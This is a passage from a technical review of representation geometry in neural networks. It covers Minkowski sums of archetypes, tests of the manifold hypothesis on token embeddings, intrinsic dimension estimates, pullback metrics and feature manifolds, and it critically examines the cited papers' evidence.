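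The two methods are not fully comparable here, because the centroids and the autoencoder's directions stood for different sets of concepts. In a third result, Shafran and colleagues report that interpretable parts made up 96% of a typical decomposition by the mixture and 29% of one by a sparse autoencoder, measured by length. These figures are not fully comparable either, because annotators judged the movement within a region by whether its neighbours had something in common, while a language model judged the autoencoder's directions by whether an existing description fitted the text.

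### Sums of convex mixtures

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a different way to combine regions and movement. They studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, which produces one vector for each small patch of an image. They first trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions, eight of which were active for each patch. It accounted for more than 88% of the variance, but its directions were less independent than the linear representation hypothesis suggests. Many formed clusters, and some came in opposite pairs, such as one direction for white shirts and another for black shirts.

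Their alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, starts from landmarks called archetypes. Archetypes come in groups, for example one group for kinds of animal and another for colours. A vector takes a weighted average within each of a few groups and adds the results:

x = Σ_i Σ_j z_ij a_ij, with z_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_ij = 1 for each active group i

The weighted averages of one group fill a convex region with the archetypes at its corners. Adding every point of one region to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum. In the invented rectangle, for example, one group contains cat (1, 1) and dog (3, 1), and the other contains adult (0, 0) and young (0, 1). A creature halfway between cat and dog and three-quarters of the way from adult to young is at (2, 1) + (0, 0.75) = (2, 1.75). All such sums fill the rectangle.

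This fits Gärdenfors's idea that concepts are convex regions, although archetypes sit at the corners of a region, while a prototype usually lies inside its category. Weights cannot exceed 1, unlike those in a sum of directions, so steering towards an archetype should strengthen a concept only until the vector reaches the archetype. Fel and colleagues suggest that this limit could explain why pushing too far along a direction often stops working.

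Their theoretical argument is based on how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1, so each output lies in the convex hull of the values. The transformer then applies a linear map to each head's output, which preserves convexity, and adds the results, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' convex regions. This argument is correct for one set of values, but the values change with every image, and the hypothesis requires archetypes that recur across images. The residual stream also contains the outputs of the MLPs, which are not averages of this kind.

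Fel and colleagues present three pieces of evidence, which they describe as preliminary. They found that the straight line between two patch vectors soon leaves the area where real vectors lie, while a path through nearest neighbours stays close to it. The nearest-neighbour path is almost guaranteed to stay close, because it runs from one real vector to the next. The straight-line result fits poorly with the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The result fits better if different inputs use different groups, since the whole set is then a union of convex regions, which need not be convex.

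They also compared the sparse autoencoder with archetypal analysis, which rebuilds each vector as a weighted average of a few archetypes from a single group. Ten archetypes per image matched the autoencoder's accuracy, but the archetypes could adapt to each image, while the autoencoder used the same list of directions for all images. Ten points also span a flat space of at most nine dimensions, and principal component analysis, which finds the best-fitting flat space, would do at least as well with nine dimensions. The result therefore shows that the patches of one image vary in only a few ways, but it doesn't particularly support convex mixtures.

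Archetypes also tended to be active in clusters, as one would expect if they came in groups. Fel and colleagues found these clusters without giving the method the boundaries between groups.

Even if the hypothesis is true, one layer's activation vectors are not enough to identify the groups. The filled rectangle is the sum of a species segment and an age segment, but it is also a single region with cat, kitten, dog and puppy at its corners. Fel and colleagues prove that the division into groups is generally not unique. They suggest looking for the missing information in the attention weights and in earlier layers' activations.

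## The manifold hypothesis and its tests

A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, and nearly every point in that space looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data lie near a manifold of much lower dimension than the surrounding space. If a layer's activation vectors also lie near such a manifold, it makes sense to ask about distances along it and whether it has loops or holes.

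Stated so loosely, the hypothesis cannot fail. Some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points, and a curve is a manifold of dimension one, provided that it may be as long and as sharply bent as necessary. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, rule this out by fixing four quantities:

- the dimension d
- the largest volume V the manifold may have (length for a curve, area for a surface)
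- the smallest reach τ it may have, where the reach is the largest distance within which every point near the manifold has a single nearest point on it
- the error ε, which is the largest average squared distance allowed between the data and the manifold

A circle of radius 2 has a reach of 2, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Sharp bends reduce the reach, and so do two sheets that almost touch.

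Fefferman and colleagues give an algorithm that reports either that some manifold fits the data within slightly looser limits than these, or that none fits within slightly tighter ones. Both can be true of the same data, so a borderline case may get either answer. The number of samples required depends on the four quantities and the desired confidence, but not on the dimension of the surrounding space, which is encouraging for layers with thousands of neurons. However, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) point out in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that nobody can run the test in practice, because the 2013 paper does not give the values of key constants.

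### Lighting, pose and the Klein bottle

The usual reason to expect data to have low dimension is that a few physical quantities determine it. Suppose someone photographs a vase while moving a lamp. A small movement of the lamp changes each pixel slightly, so the photographs trace a continuous curve in pixel space. If the lamp can move in two independent ways and the camera in three, the photographs form a set of at most five dimensions, however many pixels they have. Fefferman and colleagues give speech sounds as another example.

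They also cite a study of a large number of 3-by-3 image patches, each a point in nine dimensions. The patches lay approximately on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with no separate inside and outside. A simple family of patches shows how such a surface can arise. Let the brightness at position (x, y) be

p(ax + by)² + q(ax + by), with a² + b² = 1 and p² + q² = 1

The pair (a, b) sets the direction in which the brightness changes. The pair (p, q) sets the profile, from a steady gradient (p = 0) to a stripe (q = 0). Each pair lies on a circle, so the patch can vary in two ways, and together the pairs' values form a torus, the surface of a ring. Reversing the signs of a, b and q together leaves the patch unchanged, so two points on the torus represent each patch. Gluing these matching points together produces a Klein bottle.

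The formula also gives reason to doubt that small patches in general form a Klein bottle. Corners and bright dots on a dark background do not fit because they vary in two directions at once. A patch of clear sky barely varies, so rescaling it to the same contrast as the others makes its position depend on camera noise. The Klein bottle can therefore describe only patches dominated by a single edge or stripe. We can also infer little from it about whole photographs, which combine many patches.

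### Raw data, token embeddings and activations

The hypothesis can hold for raw data and fail for activation vectors. The usual layers cannot raise the dimension of a smooth set, so if the vase photographs form a five-dimensional set, their activation vectors form a set of at most five dimensions at every layer. But a layer can make the set cross itself. If it maps a circle to a figure eight, the result is not a manifold, because the crossing looks like an X at every magnification.

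Text is discrete, so for language models the manifold hypothesis has to be about vectors inside the network, which may be the token embeddings or the activation vectors of later layers. Evidence about one set does not establish whether the hypothesis holds for the other.

A second distinction is between one manifold and several. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but photographs of a vase and photographs of a crowd probably vary in different numbers of ways. A union of manifolds of different dimensions is therefore a more natural guess for a varied collection of images.

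### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying on the manifold. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) estimates it with TwoNN, a method by Facco and colleagues that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points are spread evenly over a manifold of dimension k. The number of points within a distance r of a given point then grows like r^k. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest one is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it is closer than s is (s/r₂)^k. It follows that the ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x^(−k), and that the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/k. For n points, the estimate is

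k ≈ n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

In the invented rectangle, every word has its nearest neighbour at distance 1 and its second-nearest at distance 2. The logarithm of the ratio of these distances is ln 2, or 0.693, for each word, so the estimate is 4/2.77 = 1.44. The uneven stretch that triples the heights changes the distances to 2 and 3. Each logarithm is then 0.405, and the estimate is 2.47, which exceeds the plane's two dimensions. Four points are far too few for either estimate to mean much, but the example shows that the estimate depends on distances and can change under a stretch that leaves the dimension the same.

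The method has to detect small differences in distance when the dimension is high. The median ratio is 2^(1/k), which is 2 on a line and 1.41 on a surface. On a 20-dimensional manifold it is only 1.035, so the second neighbour is typically just 3.5% farther away than the first. A related estimator by Levina and Bickel uses more neighbours per point.

### Measurements in six language models

Mabrok applied both estimators to activation vectors from six language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The inputs were passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and gave about 1,800 vectors per layer.

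| Model | Dimensions of the layer | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, Levina–Bickel | Last layer, Levina–Bickel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

In every model, the estimated dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The TwoNN estimate peaked at about 20 whether the layer had 768 or 2,048 dimensions, which is 1 to 3% of the available dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in image classifiers in 2019, as did Valeriani and colleagues in protein and image transformers in 2023.

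Mabrok takes these results to confirm that each layer's activation vectors lie near a smooth manifold. The results are good evidence of low dimension but weak evidence of a manifold, because the estimators return a number for any cloud of points. For example, if half the points lie on a line and the other half on a separate 30-dimensional manifold, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is halfway between 1 and 1/30. TwoNN then estimates the dimension as 1.9, although no point has a two-dimensional neighbourhood.

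The estimates also rest on only 1,800 vectors, so they describe the cloud at a coarse scale and would miss finer structure. In 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as many points. The formula also assumes independent samples, but vectors from the same passage are not independent.

Mabrok also checked flatness by measuring how much of the variation among neighbouring vectors lay outside the best-fitting flat space. The share was around one part in 100,000. This is consistent with a smooth manifold, but typical values can't rule out a few exceptional points, which Robinson and colleagues looked for.

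### Counting the neighbours of each token

Robinson and colleagues tested the token embeddings of four models. For each token, they counted the tokens within a distance r of it and plotted the log of the count against log r. On a manifold of dimension k, the count grows like r^k, so the plot should be a straight line with slope k as long as r stays below the reach.

Noise would break this rule even if the underlying shape were a manifold. For example, noise could spread a line into a long strip 0.1 wide. If we draw a circle of radius r around a point in the middle of the strip, doubling r from 0.01 to 0.02 quadruples the area of the strip inside the circle, as on a surface. Doubling r from 1 to 2 only about doubles that area, as on a line. The slope therefore falls from 2 to 1 as r grows.

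To allow for this, Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the embeddings form a fibre bundle. In the strip, the long direction is the base S, the short cross-sections are the fibres, and the two together make up the whole space T. All the fibres must have the same shape. Up to constant factors, the volume within r of a token then grows as

r^(dim T) for r ≤ ρ

(volume at ρ) + (r − ρ)^(dim S) for r ≥ ρ

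where ρ is the radius at which the ball outgrows the fibre. The base has fewer dimensions than the whole, so the slope can only decrease.

An increase in slope suggests a different kind of shape, such as a thread attached to a sheet. A small ball around a point on the thread contains only thread, so the count grows with slope 1. Once the ball reaches the sheet, the count grows faster.

Any statistically significant change of slope is therefore evidence against a manifold, and an increase is also evidence against a fibre bundle. Robinson and colleagues tested for increases separately at smaller and larger radii, with a significance threshold of 0.001. They illustrate the method with three GPT-2 tokens. The plot for "#" had a slope of about 53 and no significant break. The plot for "¢" had a break at a distance of 3.9, and the plot for "$" had breaks at 3.8 and 4.0, but none of these met the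 0.001 threshold.

### The tokens that fail

The last two columns below give the median slope at smaller and larger radii.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Smallest p-value | Fibre bundle rejections | Slope, smaller radii | Slope, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 48 | 6 |
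| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 108 | 5 |

The failing tokens include "laughable", "nuance" and "Disney" in GPT-2, "clojure" and "though" in Llemma, "ember" and "monitor" in Mistral, and "psychotic" and "Hebrew" in Pythia.

Robinson and colleagues describe GPT-2's failing tokens as ones that can only begin a word, and Pythia's as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings. But 23 of the 68 tokens they list for GPT-2 lack the label for tokens that must begin a word, and their list for Pythia includes whole words such as "reasonable", "Austria" and "chairman". Even if a clear majority of the failing tokens fit these descriptions, that would mean little without knowing how common such tokens are in the whole vocabulary.

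Robinson and colleagues also suggest that words with several meanings cause some of the failures. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to washing clothes or hiding the source of money. But many common words have several meanings, and the researchers do not compare the failing tokens with the rest.

Robinson and colleagues' test rejected the manifold hypothesis 195 times for about 164,500 tokens, a rate of 0.12%, although their abstract says it does so "frequently." With a threshold of 0.001, false positives alone would produce a rate of about 0.1%. The paper says its p-values account for multiple testing but does not explain how. If the adjustment covers a model's whole vocabulary, nearly all 195 rejections are real, because chance would produce hardly any. If it covers only the few tests on each token, most of the rejections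 could be false positives.

The broad conclusion that these spaces are not manifolds holds even under a strict correction, since multiplying each model's smallest p-value by its number of tokens still gives about 0.01 or less in all four models. The conclusion needs only one real failure per model, because a space with even one singular point is not a manifold.

The evidence against fibre bundles is weaker. Under the same correction, only the rejection for GPT-2 remains significant. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026) overstates this result by giving a p-value below 3 × 10⁻⁷ for three models, when Llemma's is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ and Mistral's is about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

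Although Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, their lists of words that fail the manifold test have no words in common. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, but false positives would also produce different lists.

### From irregular tokens to unstable answers

Robinson and colleagues conclude that if two prompts mean the same thing but only one contains a failing token, the model's response to that prompt will probably be less stable. They support this with two mathematical arguments.

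The first is that context cannot permanently remove a singularity. If the space of single tokens is not a manifold, they argue, then the spaces of sequences of w tokens and of w − 1 tokens cannot both be manifolds. The proof relies on the lemma that if the product of a manifold and a second space is a manifold, then so is the second space. This lemma is false as stated. In the 1950s, R. H. Bing constructed a space that is not a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Bing's space is much more irregular than anything one would expect from token embeddings, so the lemma may well hold under stricter assumptions.

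The second argument gives conditions under which singularities reach the output. Let ℓ be the length of the embedding vectors, w the number of tokens in the context and d the dimension of some manifold that contains the token space. If one collects m output tokens, the conditions are

2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w

For GPT-2, ℓ is 768 and w is 1,024. It needs 38 output tokens to meet the conditions if d is 14, the slope at larger radii, but 1,038 if d is 389, the slope at smaller radii, which is more than the context allows. Llemma also meets the conditions only with its larger-radius slope, while Mistral and Pythia meet them with either. Even when the conditions are met, the theorem covers only "generic" transformers, meaning almost all possible ones, and training might produce an exception.

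Neither argument includes a measurement of how much a model's answers vary. The tests used only the embedding tables. Robinson and colleagues leave experiments on responses to future work, so their claim about prompts is an untested prediction. *Curved Inference* (2025) notes that the irregularities may or may not persist in the residual stream. Mabrok believes that later layers organise the vectors into a smooth manifold, but did not follow the failing tokens through those layers.

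### Scale, noise and a finite vocabulary

A vocabulary is a finite set of separate points, so it is strictly a manifold of dimension zero, and a small enough ball around any token contains no other token. The test therefore concerns a hypothetical continuous space from which the tokens are sampled. We know such a space exists for photographs of a vase lit by a moving lamp, because the lamp could have stopped anywhere between the photographed positions, but there may be no possible tokens between "ember" and its neighbours.

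The steep slopes point to the same problem. Suppose a token has 10 others within a distance of 3.8 and 1,000 within 4.0. The slope is ln(100)/ln(4.0/3.8), or about 90. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space tend to be almost equally far apart, so they would give a steep slope without lying on a 90-dimensional manifold. Llemma's median slope at smaller radii is 4,096, the full dimension of its embedding space, so the test found no low-dimensional structure at that scale from which a token could deviate.

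A token can also fail for reasons other than a singularity:

- *Curvature*. A break in the plot counts only at radii below the reach. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots of a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that if it is really smaller, the embeddings may lie on a sharply curved manifold.
- *Edges*. The manifold test assumes a shape without edges. Near an edge, a growing ball eventually extends past it, and the slope falls. The fibre bundle test allows for edges.
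- *Uneven density*. A tight group of related tokens a short distance away makes the count jump when the ball reaches it, even on a perfectly flat surface.

Noise also limits the search for a manifold. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) works out the error guarantee for an algorithm that Fefferman and others published in 2018, which fits a manifold to noisy samples. If every coordinate has noise of size σ and the space has D dimensions, the bound on the error cannot fall below a multiple of σ√D, however many samples there are. The typical length of the noise vector is σ√D, which is 0.64 when σ = 0.01 and D = 4,096, so noise that looks negligible in each coordinate can hide fairly large features. The other part of the bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the manifold's dimension, so halving it when d = 20 again takes about a million times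 as many samples.

A failed test is therefore evidence against a smooth, gently curved and evenly sampled manifold at the radii examined. It does not show which of those assumptions failed, or what shape the activation vectors form in later layers.

### Stratified spaces

The main proposed alternative is a stratified space, made of manifolds of different dimensions joined together. In a flag on a pole, for example, the cloth has two dimensions, the pole has one, and the places where they meet are singular. Such a space would explain why the slope differs between tokens and sometimes increases with the radius. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) calls the test results compatible with a stratified space, but Robinson and colleagues warn that rejecting a manifold does not establish any particular replacement.

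More direct evidence comes from a transformer trained to control an agent in a simple environment. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game with the Volume Growth Transform* (2025) applied the neighbour-counting method to a game-playing model. *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combined that method with HADES, a statistical test for singular points. On one task, where the agent eventually had to enter a green square, 250 runs of 194 steps gave 48,500 vectors of 256 numbers. The points that HADES rejected corresponded to a pattern in the neighbour counts. This agreement between the two methods makes a false alarm less likely. The paper makes a weaker claim in a case without HADES results. It also notes that points on an edge can fail a manifold test, so some of the rejected points may mark the edge of a single sheet.

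Another response is to require smoothness only locally. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes that the embeddings in each sufficiently small neighbourhood of meaning lie near a smooth manifold or a small union of them. This assumption is compatible with all the results above, but it is much harder to refute, since one can always choose a smaller neighbourhood. A point cloud that is not a manifold as a whole can still contain smooth curves, such as the loop formed by the months in some language models.

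*Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) applies the local version of the hypothesis to choosing training problems. Its method repeatedly splits a language model's vectors for a set of problems into clusters. It stops splitting a cluster when, among other conditions, the cluster's TwoNN dimension is low and its points form one connected neighbour graph. Each cluster can have its own dimension. The mixture models that Shafran and colleagues fitted to language models also divide the space into local regions, but they give every region ten directions, so they cannot be used to test whether the dimension varies between regions.

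Variation in intrinsic dimension may be related to meaning. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee et al., 2025) estimated an intrinsic dimension for each token and found a wide range. Tokens with low dimensions often belonged to clusters with a common meaning, while those with high dimensions did not. The local geometry was similar across language models. The paper judged common meaning qualitatively, and the comparison does not show that the models use the difference in dimension.

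## Neighbourhoods and distances along a surface

If activation vectors lie along a curve or a curved surface, the straight line between two of them can leave it. Consider a circle of radius 1 with a small gap, made up of the points (cos z, sin z) for angles z from 0.25 to 6 radians. Its two ends are 0.53 apart in a straight line but 5.75 apart along the curve. The point at angle 2 is 1.54 from the end at angle 0.25 in a straight line and 1.75 along the curve. By straight-line distance, the end at 0.25 is therefore closer to the other end than to the point at angle 2. This is wrong if the curve represents something with an order, such as the years of a century.

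Geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the shape, gives the right order. Straight-line distance still matters for a linear step because it limits how much the step's scores for the two ends can differ, however long the loop between them.

Researchers rarely know the whole shape, so they usually estimate geodesics from the shortest routes along links between nearby sample points, as in the graph score for convexity. With 24 points spaced evenly around the loop and links between points no more than 0.3 apart, the route from end to end is 5.74 long, almost exactly right. Raising the limit to 0.6 adds a link across the gap, and the estimate drops to 0.53.

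### The pullback metric

With a formula for the surface, one can calculate lengths directly. Some generative models, such as variational autoencoders, produce an image from a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, using a function f called the decoder. As z varies, the outputs f(z) trace out a surface in the space of possible images. The Jacobian J of the decoder is the matrix of its rates of change, so a small latent step dz moves the output by J dz. The squared length of that movement is

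‖J dz‖² = dzᵀ JᵀJ dz

The matrix M = JᵀJ is the pullback metric. It converts latent steps into distances in output space, and it generally varies from place to place. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2022), in *Pulling back information geometry*, write the length of a latent curve γ(t) as

L = ∫ √( γ′(t)ᵀ M(γ(t)) γ′(t) ) dt

The distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest curve between them.

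The decoder f(z) = (cos z, sin z) traces the loop with the missing piece. Its Jacobian is the column (−sin z, cos z), so M = sin² z + cos² z = 1, and latent distances equal distances along the loop. Another decoder, f(w) = (cos w², sin w²) with w from 0.5 to 2.45, traces the same loop at a different speed. Here M = 4w², and the length along the loop from w₁ to w₂ is the integral of 2w, which is w₂² − w₁².

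| Two points on the loop | Gap in z | Gap in w | Pullback length from either decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles 1 and 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Angles 2.25 and 4 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The two sets of coordinates disagree about whether the middle point is halfway between the others. The pullback lengths agree.

### Distances that survive retraining

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* that this agreement is general. If two models produce the same distribution of outputs, no amount of data can show which has the right latent coordinates. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if all such models give it the same value. Pullback distances and angles are identifiable, unlike latent coordinates, because they are measured on the surface of outputs, which the models share.

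The proof needs four assumptions:

- The latent space is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- The decoder is smooth and never sends two latent points to the same output.
- The Jacobian has full column rank, so every small latent step changes the output. The decoder with w² would break this rule at w = 0, where its Jacobian is zero.
- All the decoders under comparison trace the same surface.

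The second assumption is the most restrictive. Normalising flows and diffusion models satisfy it, but ordinary variational autoencoders need not. Most hidden layers of a classifier fail it if we treat the rest of the network as the decoder. For example, the last layer of ResNet-50 has fewer outputs than inputs, so many activation vectors must produce the same scores.

Syrota and colleagues also show that ordinary straight-line distance between latent points can be identifiable only if the surface can be flattened, like a rolled-up sheet of paper, without changing any distance along it. Every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances because a sphere cannot be flattened this way.

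To test the theory, they trained 30 models from different random starting values and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this for handwritten digits, using a decoder that met all the assumptions, and for photographs of faces, using an ordinary variational autoencoder. In both cases, geodesic distances varied less between models, relative to their average, than straight-line distances did. Unusually, the statistical test took this claim as its null hypothesis, so it cannot confirm it, but the test statistics of −8.6 and −22.3 would strongly reject the opposite claim. Some variation remained in the geodesic distances, as expected, because retrained models never produce exactly the same distribution.

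### The choice of output metric

A distance can be identifiable without being informative. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a rule that sets the distance between any two different points to 1. The pullback metric is more useful, but how useful it is depends on how one measures distances between outputs.

Suppose the second coordinate of the loop is a length, and someone records it in millimetres instead of centimetres. Its values become ten times as large, and M changes from 1 to sin² z + 100 cos² z. A small step near angle π, where the loop runs vertically, is now ten times as long, while the same step near π/2 is as long as before. All decoders of the loop will give these new distances, just as they all gave the old ones.

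Syrota and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that most data come with units, which makes the choice easier. This is less convincing for images. If a pattern of fine black and white stripes shifts by the width of one stripe, every pixel changes as much as it can, but most people would notice no difference. Syrota and colleagues also reply that the method uses the output metric only for tiny steps along the surface, never for the straight line between two distant outputs. This is an advantage because it avoids shortcuts across the gap.

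Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. They look for small, recognisable changes to an image that would change a classifier's answer. They argue that a search using pixel distances can end in changes that fool the classifier but mean nothing to a person. An ordinary classifier's features are little better, because tiny changes to an image can alter them drastically. The team instead measures distances between the features of vision models trained to resist such changes, and reports better results than earlier methods on three image datasets. Their method still depends on a choice of metric, because its latent distances are based on straight-line distances in the layers of another network.

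For decoders that output probabilities, Arvanitidis and colleagues use the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures how easily one could tell two probability distributions apart from samples. For a choice between categories, the distance between distributions p and q is

arccos( Σ √(p_i q_i) )

Under the Fisher–Rao metric with two categories, a change from 50% to 50.9% has a length of 0.009, while a change from 99% to 99.9% has a length of 0.069. Subtracting the probabilities would make these changes equal. The Fisher–Rao metric is a natural choice, though not the only one, if the difference between rare and very rare events matters.

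### Features as metric spaces

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) compares distances in representation space with distances in the concept itself, which requires no decoder. It defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every two of them. The feature "year" might be an interval in which the distance between two years is the number of years between them. For dates, a circle is more natural, because 31 December is one day from 1 January. A feature that is either present or absent has only one value, and in a hierarchy the distance between two values is the number of steps between them in a tree.

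Their first assumption is the continuous correspondence hypothesis. Let φ(z) be the part of the activation vector that represents the value z, scaled to length one. Under the hypothesis, φ is continuous and no two values share a representation. If the set of values is compact, the inverse of φ is also continuous, so φ is a homeomorphism and the representations have the same topology as the feature. An interval of years must become a curve with two ends, and a circle of dates must become a closed loop. Either can bend in any way, as long as it does not cross itself.

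Without compactness, the inverse may not be continuous. For example, the map from z to (cos z, sin z) sends the interval of angles [0, 2π), with ordinary distance |z − z′|, onto a circle. The map is continuous and one-to-one, but its inverse is not continuous, because two points on either side of (1, 0) can be close together while their angles differ by almost 2π. Adding the endpoint 2π would make the interval compact, but 0 and 2π would then share a representation, violating the hypothesis that the map is one-to-one.

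The second assumption concerns distance. For values that are close enough together, the cosine similarity of their representations must depend only on the distance d between them:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²)

Here g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. Modell and colleagues then prove that every path of finite length through the feature and the corresponding path through the representations have lengths that agree up to one constant:

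length in representation space = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the feature

In outline, the proof starts from the earlier identity for unit vectors, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b). For a short step, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance between the two representations is approximately −2g′(0)d². Each short step in the feature is therefore multiplied by √(−2g′(0)), and adding up the steps gives the theorem.

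On a unit circle, φ(z) = (cos z, sin z) and the feature distance d is the angle between two points. Their cosine similarity is cos d, or about 1 − d²/2 for small angles. This makes g′(0) = −1/2, so the constant is √1 = 1, which is correct because the length of an arc on a unit circle equals its angle in radians. With the angle in degrees, the constant would be π/180, or about 0.017, which only converts degrees to radians.

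Much of the result follows from the second assumption, which already requires equal short steps in the feature to have equal lengths everywhere along the curve. The theorem adds that bends between distant points do not matter. The length of the path along the curve still reflects how far apart two points' values are, even when their cosine similarity does not.

Modell and colleagues also suggest why a network might bend a simple line through many dimensions. If years lay on a straight line, a linear step could compute only scores that rise or fall steadily with the year. It could not compute a score that peaks in the middle of the century, such as −(z − 0.5)² = −z² + z − 0.25, where z runs from 0 to 1 over the century. A linear step can compute this score if the representation also contains z² in a separate direction, which turns the line into a curve.

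### Colours, years and dates

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three features. For colours and dates, they used an OpenAI text-embedding model that produces vectors of 3,072 numbers. For the years 1900 to 1999, they used activation vectors from the seventh layer of GPT-2 small and isolated the information about years with a sparse autoencoder.

The colours formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The dates also formed a loop. The colour result is partly due to the choice of inputs, because the researchers had removed very pale and very bright colours. In a fuller set, saturation and lightness could vary too, and representing the colours would require a surface instead of a loop.

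The years formed a winding curve. To check their order, Modell and colleagues linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route from 1900 to every other year. Between a year and its position on the curve, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.97 and Spearman's was over 0.99. The order is therefore almost perfect, as a homeomorphism requires.

At first, lengths along the curve were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were more spread out. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 minus the year, choosing 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The correlation between the two sets of distances rose to 0.99. The rank correlations did not change, because the new scale keeps the years in the same order.

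This shows how little topology determines distance, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. Any curve of finite length matches some scale exactly, since the distance between two values can be defined as the length of curve between them. The theory makes a testable prediction only if researchers choose the scale in advance, and here they chose it after a simpler one had failed. The logarithm is at least a simple formula with a plausible rationale. A good test would be whether the same formula, with a different release date, fits other models.

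For dates, the circular distance the researchers proposed in advance gave a correlation of 0.97. They describe the match for colours as only weakly plausible.

All the results for text embeddings depend on keeping only the first few principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation. The discarded components also contained clear structure, so the full embeddings of dates or colours differ in further ways that the simple circles miss. A single false link, like the one across the gap in the loop, can cause enormous errors in the estimated geodesics, and Modell and colleagues warn that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. None of the tests changed the vectors inside a model, so they do not show whether GPT-2 uses the distances between years.

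### Full distances and neighbourhoods in brains and networks

If straight-line distances are partly arbitrary and geodesics are hard to estimate, it would help to know how much distance information researchers need. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023) compares full distances with simpler descriptions that keep little more than which points are neighbours.

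Neuroscientists often describe a brain region by a table of the distances between its responses to different pictures. Lin and Kriegeskorte simplified such tables with two thresholds, l and u. Distances up to l become 0, distances of u or more become 1, and those in between rise evenly from 0 to 1. With l = 1 and u = 2.1, the invented rectangle's distances of 1, 2 and 2.24 become 0, 0.91 and 1. When the two thresholds are almost equal, the table shows only whether two responses are neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte call these simplified tables topological, although the tables do not count loops or holes.

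The reason for the thresholds is that very small distances may be mostly noise, while very large ones may not matter. Once two responses are far enough apart to distinguish easily, moving them further apart makes little difference.

The first test used brain scans of 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. For each person, Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify eight visual regions by comparing that person's tables with averages from everyone else. The near-binary tables did not perform significantly differently from those that kept most of the distance information, but tables that recorded only the very closest neighbours did significantly worse.

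The second test was to identify the layer in ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier, each trained from different starting values. The two kinds of table again performed about equally when the distances contained little noise. With more noise, the tables with fuller distance information did better. One reason for simplifying the tables was to reduce the effect of noise, and this result goes against it. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that their results don't support replacing distances with neighbourhoods in general.

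Identifying a layer is also fairly easy. Two descriptions can both be enough to distinguish layer three from layer seven even if one discards information the network uses.

They also tried geodesic distances, which are much more sensitive to small changes in how a shape connects. Closing the gap in the loop would leave the straight-line distance between its two ends at 0.53 but reduce the geodesic distance from 5.75 to about 0.53. The geodesic distance between two stimuli also depends on which other stimuli are in the experiment, because the shortest route runs through them.

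### The Platonic representation hypothesis

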